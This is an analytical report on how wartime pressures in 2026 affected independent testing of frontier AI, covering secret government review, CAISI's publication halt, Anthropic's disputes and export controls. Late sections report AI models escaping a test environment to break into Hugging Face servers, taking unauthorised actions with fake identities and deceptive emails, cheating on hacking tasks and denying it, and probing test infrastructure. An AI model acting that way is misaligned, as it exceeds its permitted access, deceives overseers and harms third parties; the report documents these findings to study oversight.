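The department argues that slow approval also leads to deaths. In a January speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". Soldiers with an outdated model may miss a threat or hit the wrong building when a newer one would have done better, and the frontier models of 2026 improved greatly within months. Kane and Chaudhry, who want much more evaluation, agree that many of the barriers should have been removed sooner. They add that haste can defeat its own purpose,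 because troops will bypass a system they have learned not to trust.

Both readings are easier to defend for some rules than for others. Dropping a duplicate form helps everyone, but skipping the only test of a targeting program on bad data risks other people's lives. There is no public list of the board's waivers, so outsiders can't tell how many were of each kind.

Some evidence suggests that the department did not, or could not, remove every obstacle. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that on 31 August the department approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work only "after months of security testing". Kane and Chaudhry report that the department also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and had said nothing about their status by mid-August.

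Security testing probably lasted because a security failure would hurt the department itself, through stolen data or a hacked network. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which the board cannot waive, also requires some of it. But security testers mainly check whether an intruder can get into a system or secrets can get out. A model could pass months of this testing and still invent a fact, misread an image or recommend the wrong target.

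## Who could still test frontier models and publish the results in 2026?

CAISI, a civilian unit that published some of its results, was the US government's main tester of frontier models until June 2026. That month President Trump gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the defence department, and the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. METR and the British government kept examining American models and publishing their findings.

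### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reprints the text with comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Officials had 60 days to develop classified standard tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director, after consulting several other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

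Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing covered models. The framework lets a developer give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "trusted partners", organisations that receive it early to strengthen their defences. For example, a bank might use the model to find and fix flaws in its software before criminals get the same tool. The order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement, so a developer can legally release a model without taking part.

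The NSA is well qualified to judge hacking tools, since it breaks into foreign networks and protects American military ones. But it isn't independent under the definition used here, because its director answers to the defence secretary, who wants new models fielded quickly. Daniel Remler of CNAS calls it a mystery that CAISI, given its experience, is not at least a co-leader.

Remler's colleague James Sanders considers the classified benchmarks unusual, because evaluators often hide their test questions but routinely publish their methods and results. Sanders also points out that officials must either keep the threshold fixed or raise it over time. If the threshold were the ability to break into a simulated company network within ten hours, two models might meet it in June 2026 and 30 a year later. Officials would then have to review all 30, or raise the threshold and ignore models that would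 have qualified for review a year earlier. Either choice may be sensible, but outsiders can't tell which one the NSA has made.

The review covers hacking but not other dangers, such as help with making biological weapons. It also applies only to models that a company plans to release, although companies use unreleased models in their own research. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A review in the last month before release could easily have come too late to prevent this.

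### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. According to Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, citing national security, told CAISI to stop releasing reports on its evaluations of advanced models.

Republican Senator Ted Budd objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help researchers outside government and noted that CAISI had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

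CAISI kept publishing about Chinese models. It assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the reported halt. In July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The halt therefore either applied only to American models or had exceptions. Budd relied on press reports of the instruction, so the instruction's exact scope is unclear.

CAISI has apparently published no assessment of an American model since June. NIST's AI news list in early December showed none from 2026, but the list is incomplete, because it omits the GLM-5.2 assessment. In late 2024 CAISI's predecessor and UK AISI published joint tests of one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, but most of CAISI's evaluations seem to have stayed private. The halt therefore removed less published information than it first appears to have. Its larger effect may come later, if CAISI finds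 a serious fault in an American model and cannot tell the public.

In 2025 the Trump administration told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate. In a letter to the commerce secretary on 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna cited reports that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer covered either topic (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). National security is a weak explanation for the omission, since a list of questions that a Chinese chatbot refuses to answer would be of little use to a hacker.

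The cause may have been disorder at CAISI. Khanna wrote in his letter that the White House removed its head, Collin Burns, in April after four days, and that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director then ran CAISI temporarily. Khanna also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

In the autumn, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) for an unrelated reason. Trump had begun a campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes. According to the NIST website, the center's mandate still covers American models and includes biological and chemical weapons as well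 as hacking.

### The withheld framework and the lawsuit

The framework is voluntary, but developers had reasons to cooperate. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic. Given 90 minutes to comply, the company suspended worldwide access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, later sued for the framework. Its *Complaint* (2026) says the government had never before used its export-control authority to control access to an AI model.

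The White House finished the framework by its early August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Trump's order had classified the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

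Some details leaked after officials met AI companies on 4 August. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be exempt, although they include some of the Chinese models that most worry US officials.

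OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped shape the rules for reviewing their own models by sending joint comments on a draft. They asked to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference, and the White House agreed, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. The companies' customers and outside testers could not read the rules.

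Protect Democracy requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Two weeks later, the government released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, a post by the AI critic Marcus (2026), clarifies that "partly" means "very partly". The agencies and Protect Democracy then agreed on what to search for, but on 30 October the government refused to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

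The refusal came with an index of 30 withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- The only record that the government cited for its legal authority is a draft executive order from 24 May, more than a week before Trump signed the final one.
- The other 28 records are messages that told AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before its release. They date from 25 June to 17 September.

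Even without the documents, the index shows that officials were already deciding who could have early access five weeks before they finished the framework, and that they kept doing so after Protect Democracy had sued.

The government said releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". The exemption it cited covers only properly classified information, but an official had described the framework as unclassified in August. Officials may have classified it later, or the text may contain classified details such as the threshold. The government also claimed the lists of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments.

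The refusal came 84 days after the original request. If a company releases a new model every six weeks, two models would have gone through a secret review in that time. Even a successful lawsuit may therefore produce rules that no longer apply to the newest models.

### How much of the framework needed to be secret?

In a social media post quoted by PBS, the White House said that under the June order, developers would share models with strong hacking abilities so that the government could protect critical infrastructure and improve its own defences. It added that it was not overseeing all new models, because doing so would harm free speech and innovation. The case for hiding the benchmarks is fairly strong, since criminals could use detailed hacking tests to measure and improve their own tools.

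On 3 August, Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly asked the administration for a public framework and an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They wanted to know which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions could drive customers to Chinese models.

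The libertarian Cato Institute made a similar argument from the other side of politics. Its analyst Juan Londoño had called the June order "a step in the right direction", but became more critical once the White House withheld the framework. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) accepts that officials should hide anything that would help an attacker, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. He argues that people cannot trust a test if they don't know what it measures.

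A calculation supports Londoño's point. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and a test passes 95 percent of safe models. If it also passes 90 percent of dangerous ones, a model that passes still has a 9.5 percent chance of being dangerous, so customers learn almost nothing from a pass. If it passes only 20 percent of dangerous models, the chance falls to 2.3 percent. Customers could learn how strict the test is from its past error rates, without seeing its questions.

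In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to release the framework. More than two dozen groups from the left and right signed it, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute. These groups disagree about how much the government should regulate AI, so their shared complaint about secrecy is harder to dismiss as an argument for or against regulation.

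A Semafor columnist was less worried. The columnist agreed that secret testing does not inspire confidence, but thought the government had little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe and private companies know more about AI safety than officials do. In the columnist's view, the framework mainly gives the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep secret anyway.

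The framework's seven pages and vague definitions fit the columnist's view. But a short document is also easy to publish, and the 28 messages about trusted partners show that officials used the process to make real decisions. A software company left off the list would have wanted to know why its competitor got the model first, even if the rules were crude.

### Who kept testing and publishing

The order did not restrict what private evaluators could publish. On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation the same day, based on about 1,300 records of what the AI agents had done. The public therefore had an outside account of the attack within about six weeks, while the government's framework was still secret. But the two groups could examine the records only because OpenAI invited them.

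UK AISI also published findings about American models. In July it tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safety filters switched off and access to the internet. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. These included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. UK AISI disclosed this even though the incident also exposed weaknesses in its own controls.

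The British institute also continued to work with CAISI. Khanna's letter quotes their July finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations during the tests. The two could still cooperate and publish under their own names, at least when testing a Chinese model.

NIST kept producing guidance on how to test. In the autumn CAISI released advice on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. On 24 November it asked for public comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, such as making a weapon. Such guidance helps other testers do better work, but it doesn't include results for any particular model.

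| Tester | Access to American frontier models | Published findings about one since June 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Full access to their own | Yes, including OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack |
| METR and Redwood Research | When a developer invites them | Yes, on the same attack |
| UK AISI | Voluntary agreements | Yes, on unauthorised actions during its tests |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements | None on NIST's news list, though it published on Chinese models |
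| NSA and other agencies under the June order | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release | None known; the benchmarks are classified |

Independent evaluation therefore survived in 2026, but nearly all of it depended on the companies. Americans could learn more about some American models from UK AISI, a British government body, than from their own government.

### Did the war with Iran cause the change?

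Trump signed the order about three months after the war began, but the order does not mention Iran, and the public evidence suggests the war did not prompt it. The legal news service Mondaq attributes the order to new models that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.

The drafting history also fits this explanation. An earlier version would have given the government 90 days of access. According to CNAS, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, reportedly persuaded Trump to withdraw that version at the last moment by warning that heavy regulation would slow the country in its race with China. The reported dispute was about industry and a peacetime rival, and a government at peace would probably have worried about the same models.

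The war may still have had some influence. Officials who feared Iranian cyberattacks would have had more reason to want early access to hacking tools and to keep their tests secret. But neither the order nor the White House's public explanation of it contains evidence of this, and the timing alone is weak support. The export controls on Anthropic and the halt at CAISI both came within two weeks of the order, which suggests they were part of the same response to the new models.

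The order also added some safety review. The administration had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day and resisted most new rules after that, but in June 2026 it created a regular way for several agencies to examine a model's hacking abilities before release. CAISI had already tested some unreleased models, but the NSA has expertise and classified information that CAISI lacks. By the autumn, the government was probably testing more than it had in the spring, while telling the public less about the results.

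### Speed, centralization, secrecy or waiver?

Secrecy is by far the clearest of the four effects. The government classified the benchmarks and the threshold, withheld an unclassified framework and reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing. This made much of its testing closed, although the main fear was hacking and the main rival was not the country the United States was fighting.

Centralization is also visible, but incomplete. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the White House intervened directly in CAISI's publications. In October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). But nobody has the authority over frontier AI that General Groves had over the atomic bomb. The order divides the work among the Treasury, the NSA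 and the homeland security department, and Nolan reports that a mixture of officials will carry out the reviews.

Little evidence suggests that review became faster. The 30-day window is shorter than the 90 days in the abandoned draft, but developers had no fixed government review before June, so the window may lengthen the wait for a new model.

Officials did not need a waiver, because no federal law required anyone to test a frontier model before its release and the framework was voluntary. A developer could skip the review without asking permission, and because the list of participants was secret, the public might not have found out.

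## Would a war between AI powers go further?

A war between the United States and China would put safety review under pressures that the 2026 war with Iran did not. It would most likely start over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. American officials would have more reason to hide test reports, because China could use them to build its own frontier model. The war with Iran gave officials little new reason to hide the reports, because Iran could not have used them that way.

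### What a larger war would add

Almost anything published about a frontier model might help a rival that builds its own. A report on how testers bypassed a model's safeguards could show Chinese hackers how to attack a system that American troops relied on. Delay would also seem more dangerous, because officials could argue that each month without a better model raised the chance of defeat. A long war might also require the government to decide who gets chips, electricity and engineers.

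Nobody knows how likely such a war is. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific, warned senators that the threat to Taiwan could materialize within six years. In February 2023 the CIA director, William Burns, said that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had told the armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to do so. Neither official's statement included a probability. Even a risk of only 2 percent a year would add up to about 18 percent over a decade (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18).

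### What the US government could do to a developer

The table lists five measures from mild to severe, with their probable effects.

| Measure | Outside testers | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders under the Defense Production Act | May wait behind government work for computing time and staff | Continues, but reports made to the government under the Act can stay confidential |
| Export controls on a model | Foreign institutes and foreign staff need a licence | Papers mostly stay legal, but foreigners cannot check them against the model |
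| Secrecy rules | Only people with clearance can take part | Classified results disappear |
| Control by many small steps | Need the government's permission as well as the company's | Shrinks one document at a time |
| A single state project | None, unless the government appoints them | Only what the government chooses to release |

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president order a company to accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, points out that officials have mostly used it for physical goods such as metals and medical supplies. An order for computing time would fit that pattern. If a developer had 100,000 chips and the army took 60,000, outside testers would compete with paying customers for the other 40,000.

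The Act can also support safety review. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of powerful models send their safety-test results to the government, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* But companies can ask for confidential treatment of what they report, so the public may not see it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the defence department threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic drop its own safety limits. The company's contract let the department use Claude for intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude's training and testing did not show it to be safe for those uses. The ban on autonomous warfare therefore came partly from the developer's own safety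 review, and the contract gave that review some force.

Hegseth's January strategy required contracts to allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or he might use the Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

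Anthropic refused, and on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The war with Iran began the next day, and Central Command used Claude in it while the department prepared to remove the model. Hegseth went ahead with the designation and did not use the Act, so no court has decided whether the Act can force a developer to remove a safety limit.

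Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. In its order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". This is the clearest sign in the 2026 record that the war itself weakened a check on the government. However, the judges did not rule on whether the designation was lawful, and they sped up the case.

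In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them, though she accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, and its lawyers had conceded before the ruling that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands.

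A month later the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's fear that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

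Neither designation stopped METR or UK AISI from testing Claude, or Anthropic from publishing. But they endanger review indirectly, because a developer that tells the armed forces its model is not reliable enough for a task now risks losing all its defence business. One appeals court has approved that penalty for now. Lin found that the government's actions had discouraged speech. The Washington judges saw no evidence in April that Anthropic had stopped speaking out, though a smaller company with fewer other customers might have.

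### Export controls on a model

Both Anthropic and the government confirmed the export restriction of June 2026. Anthropic announced it, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew it in a public post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The Commerce Department had imposed it through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular item. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. This included its own foreign employees, because the rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic suspended access worldwide because it could not separate foreign users from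 American ones at short notice.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered this bypass minor. It added that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped to attack those safeguards for thousands of hours in total before release.

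Officials acted partly as safety reviewers, with a power that reviewers usually lack. They saw a possible fault, stopped a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and let it return 18 days later. But they published no test results, so outsiders could not tell whether the fault justified the stop or whether anyone had fixed it. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by statute.

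The legal basis is also uncertain. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is doubtful that access to a model counts as an export, and there is an exception for software that is already widely distributed. On 23 June the legal software company Legion sued because its developers in Canada had lost access, SC Magazine UK reports. The government withdrew the controls a week later.

In a war with China, the US government would have more reason to keep controls like those it placed on Anthropic's Mythos in June. UK AISI and foreign researchers working for METR would then need an American licence to examine an American model. When officials partly relaxed the June controls, they first restored access to Mythos for more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Chatham House's *The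 US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the original ban had also shut out cyber defenders from partner countries.

### Secrecy orders

Existing secrecy law is poorly suited to AI. A developer can avoid patent secrecy orders by keeping its training methods as trade secrets, and the "restricted data" rules cover only atomic energy. The easiest way to extend classification to a developer is by contract. If the army pays for a version of a model or supplies secret data to test it, officials can classify the results. Testers with clearance could still do good work, but university researchers would not see their findings.

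Congress could go further and make certain training methods secret from the moment anyone discovers them, as it did for atomic weapons data in 1946. A graduate student with a new technique might then need permission to publish it. Such a law would be much harder to enforce than the 1946 one, because thousands of people in many countries do this research on ordinary computers.

### Soft nationalization

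Soft nationalization means that a government gains control over a private company through many small steps, without buying or seizing it. The Cairo Review describes a likely sequence for the United States. The government would first obtain information through testing and reporting, then attach conditions to model releases. Next, it would bring developers into classified work and direct some of their computing capacity. It would seize a company only if these steps failed or a crisis came.

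By the end of 2026, parts of the first three steps were in place. Developers shared models with the government before release, officials had decided who could use Mythos, and eight suppliers had clearance for the most secret military networks. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, which is part of the department that had called their company a risk. It also names four triggers for tighter control. A war over Taiwan could produce two of them, military dependence on AI and a geopolitical shock.

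This path is probably the most dangerous for outside testers because there is no single decision for them to oppose. An official might ask a developer to delay one report, then to have METR's staff security-cleared before the next test, then to leave a chapter out of a system card. Each request could be reasonable, and a company that depends on government contracts would find it hard to refuse.

### A single state project

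In the extreme case, the government would merge the leading developers into one project, as it gathered physicists for the Manhattan Project in the 1940s. Outside testers would have to join the project or stop testing. State laws such as California's would probably no longer apply, because states generally cannot regulate federal operations. Whether one project would be safer than several competing companies is a separate question.

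The president could not easily do this alone. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress. The government would also have to pay the owners. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion in May 2026, roughly a year of US defence spending. Congress might still agree if it believed the country was losing a major war, and the law and the price could then change quickly.

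### Exemptions already in the law

Some legal protections would weaken in a war without anyone repealing them. The EU AI Act applies to a model sold to both armies and hospitals, but a separate version made only for an army can fall outside it. The US defence department has used a separate version of Claude, called Claude Gov, since March 2025. Claude Gov records risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, so it has little view of how the model is used.

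An American export ban could also remove a model from the Act's reach. If the developer stopped selling the model in Europe, regulators there would have no product on the market to examine.

California's SB 53 lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Readers would therefore usually know that something was missing. In a war, however, a developer could truthfully say that nearly every test of hacking or weapons knowledge concerned national security, and the public might receive a system card made up mostly of redaction notices.

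### What is known about China

China's National Defence Mobilization Law has been in force since July 2010. If the country's sovereignty, unity or security is threatened, the standing committee of the legislature can decide to mobilize, and the president issues the order. The government can then requisition civilian property and place special controls on industries such as telecommunications, information networks and energy. The law predates frontier models, but its powers are broad enough to cover data centres and the companies that run them.

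China also has compulsory safety rules for AI, which the United States lacks at the federal level. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have needed a security assessment and an official filing if their service could influence public opinion. To meet a 2024 technical standard, they must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and human reviewers must find at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 or more answers acceptable. Most of the risks listed in the standard concern content, such as subversion, discrimination or false information, so a model could pass and still pursue aims that its developers did not intend. The 2023 rules exempt models that are not offered to the public, so they would not apply to a secret military system.

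The Cairo Review expects that in a Taiwan crisis Beijing would tighten its hold on AI companies in stages, starting with stricter licensing, compulsory government access and control over computing power. It would formally seize the companies only as a last resort, because doing so could drive away the researchers they depend on.

Outsiders can see little of how review works in practice. Regulators publish lists of approved services but not the test results. Even the extent of Chinese AI developers' military work is disputed. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that they are deeply involved, while a US official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military. Foreign researchers can examine Chinese open-weight models, but a government at war could end new releases. Each side would then have to guess what the other was building, as American intelligence agencies once guessed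 about Soviet missiles. The Cairo Review warns that each government already tends to interpret the other's oversight of AI companies as preparation for war.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison with 1942

The atomic bomb began as a government project with one customer, whereas private companies own the leading AI models. In the essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard argues that private ownership makes coercion self-defeating. If the government forces a company to remove a model's refusals, a few senior researchers resign, work slows, investors lose confidence, and the government ends up controlling a lab that no longer leads. This is a thought experiment about one company in a dispute, with rivals ready to hire its staff. If the government controlled every American developer, researchers who resigned could not move to a freer one. Many might not want to leave anyway, since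 the physicists of 1942 mostly joined the bomb project willingly.

A secret model that only officers use lacks two protections that public AI has. First, more than a billion people use AI, and they find faults that a small team would miss. If a dangerous response appears once in a million conversations, ten testers who hold 1,000 conversations each have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it, while a public service with 100 million daily conversations will produce it about 100 times a day. Second, users complain when a government switches off a product they rely on.

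Open-weight models give outsiders something to study that no government can recall. In June 2026 Andrew Strait of UK AISI said they might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems (Figueiredo 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). But many of the best come from China. If war stopped new releases while secret development continued at its old pace, the newest public model would be about two and a half years behind after two years.

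The published literature on AI is also far larger than the literature on fission was in 1940. Physicists stopped publishing on fission that year, about a year after its discovery and before anyone had built a reactor. Researchers have publicly described how large AI models work, how they fail and how to test them, so a future critic would at least know what questions to ask. This knowledge would become outdated, however, and developers were already withholding many details of their newest models in peacetime.

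Finally, allied governments now have testers of their own. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly did not give UK AISI early access to its Mythos 5.1 model, although it gave access to similar American organisations (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, called this "just the start of what is to come". One missed model is weak evidence of a trend, but allies are not guaranteed access. The United States cut off much of its atomic cooperation with Britain in early 1943, while they were fighting a war together, and restored it only that August. If Britain got access to secret American models, UK AISI might have to stop publishing what it found.

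### A war over Taiwan could slow AI itself

By a common estimate, Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, including most of those used to train frontier models. A blockade or invasion could stop the supply within days. New factories in Arizona would replace only part of it, and in 2025 many of the AI chips made there still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.

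Suppose the world's stock of AI chips would normally triple in a year, and 90 percent of the new chips come from Taiwan. Without the Taiwanese chips, the stock would grow by 20 percent instead of 200. Progress would continue, because existing chips would keep working and researchers would still find better methods, but developers would probably train fewer very large models. If a new model were released every six months instead of every six weeks, testers who needed 90 days could finish before the next release.

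The shortage could also make review worse. Officials rationing chips might see an outside test as a waste of computing time. The United States might lose more than China, which already makes some of its AI chips at home because American export controls limit what it can buy. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader takes larger risks as its advantage shrinks. Washington might then cut testing to protect its lead, even though the shortage gave it more time to test.

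## Would losing outside scrutiny make an AI catastrophe more likely?

The argument that losing outside scrutiny would make a catastrophe more likely has four steps. War removes outside review. People are then less likely to notice that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues unintended aims. Unaware of the problem, they give the model more power than they otherwise would. The model then does irreversible damage.

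Every step has to happen, so the whole chain is less likely than any one of them. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a war stops outside review, a 10 percent chance that a developer has built a seriously misaligned model without noticing, and a 30 percent chance that outsiders would have found the fault and got it fixed. Suppose also that the model has a 40 percent chance of getting enough power to cause a disaster, and that a disaster has a 25 percent chance of being permanent. The product is 0.15 percent, or about one in 670. These figures are invented, and if any of them were zero, the product would be zero. But if the disaster killed everyone, a one in 670 chance of it would still amount to about 12 million deaths on average.

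The record of 2026 only partly supports the claim that war removes outside review. The White House reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its tests, but outside evaluators kept working. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the AI agents that developers use internally. They took part by choice, so a larger war could easily end such access. The claim that war removes outside review fails if outside testers keep their access, with security clearance if necessary. A cleared tester who doesn't answer to the people who want the model is still independent, even if the public can't read the results.

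### What outside evaluators have found

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented case of outsiders correcting a developer. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. The evidence included a survey with too small a sample, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including its own evaluations of the model.

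A disagreement over the August report had larger consequences. Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and judged that the report understated the acceleration. The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains this rule and argues that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

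In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. The same week, as Cotra notes, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

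Someone who studied only released models could have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that those models' scores are consistent with a single jump and an otherwise steady pace, and that the acceleration shows up once unreleased models are included. METR could include the unreleased models because Anthropic gave it their scores. The public still can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

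Other outside reviews have found problems. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models UK AISI tested on hacking tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its detector may have missed some cases. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test infrastructure.

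Developers also find serious failures themselves. Anthropic disclosed in August that its bioweapon filters had not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. However, the gap had lasted eleven months.

These outsiders found weak arguments, an understated trend, poor monitoring and cheating, but none found a model with dangerous aims that its developer had overlooked. Their findings are good evidence that outsiders correct developers, but only indirect evidence that they would prevent a catastrophe. Losing outside review would cause a fault to go unnoticed only if outsiders would have found it and company staff would not have.

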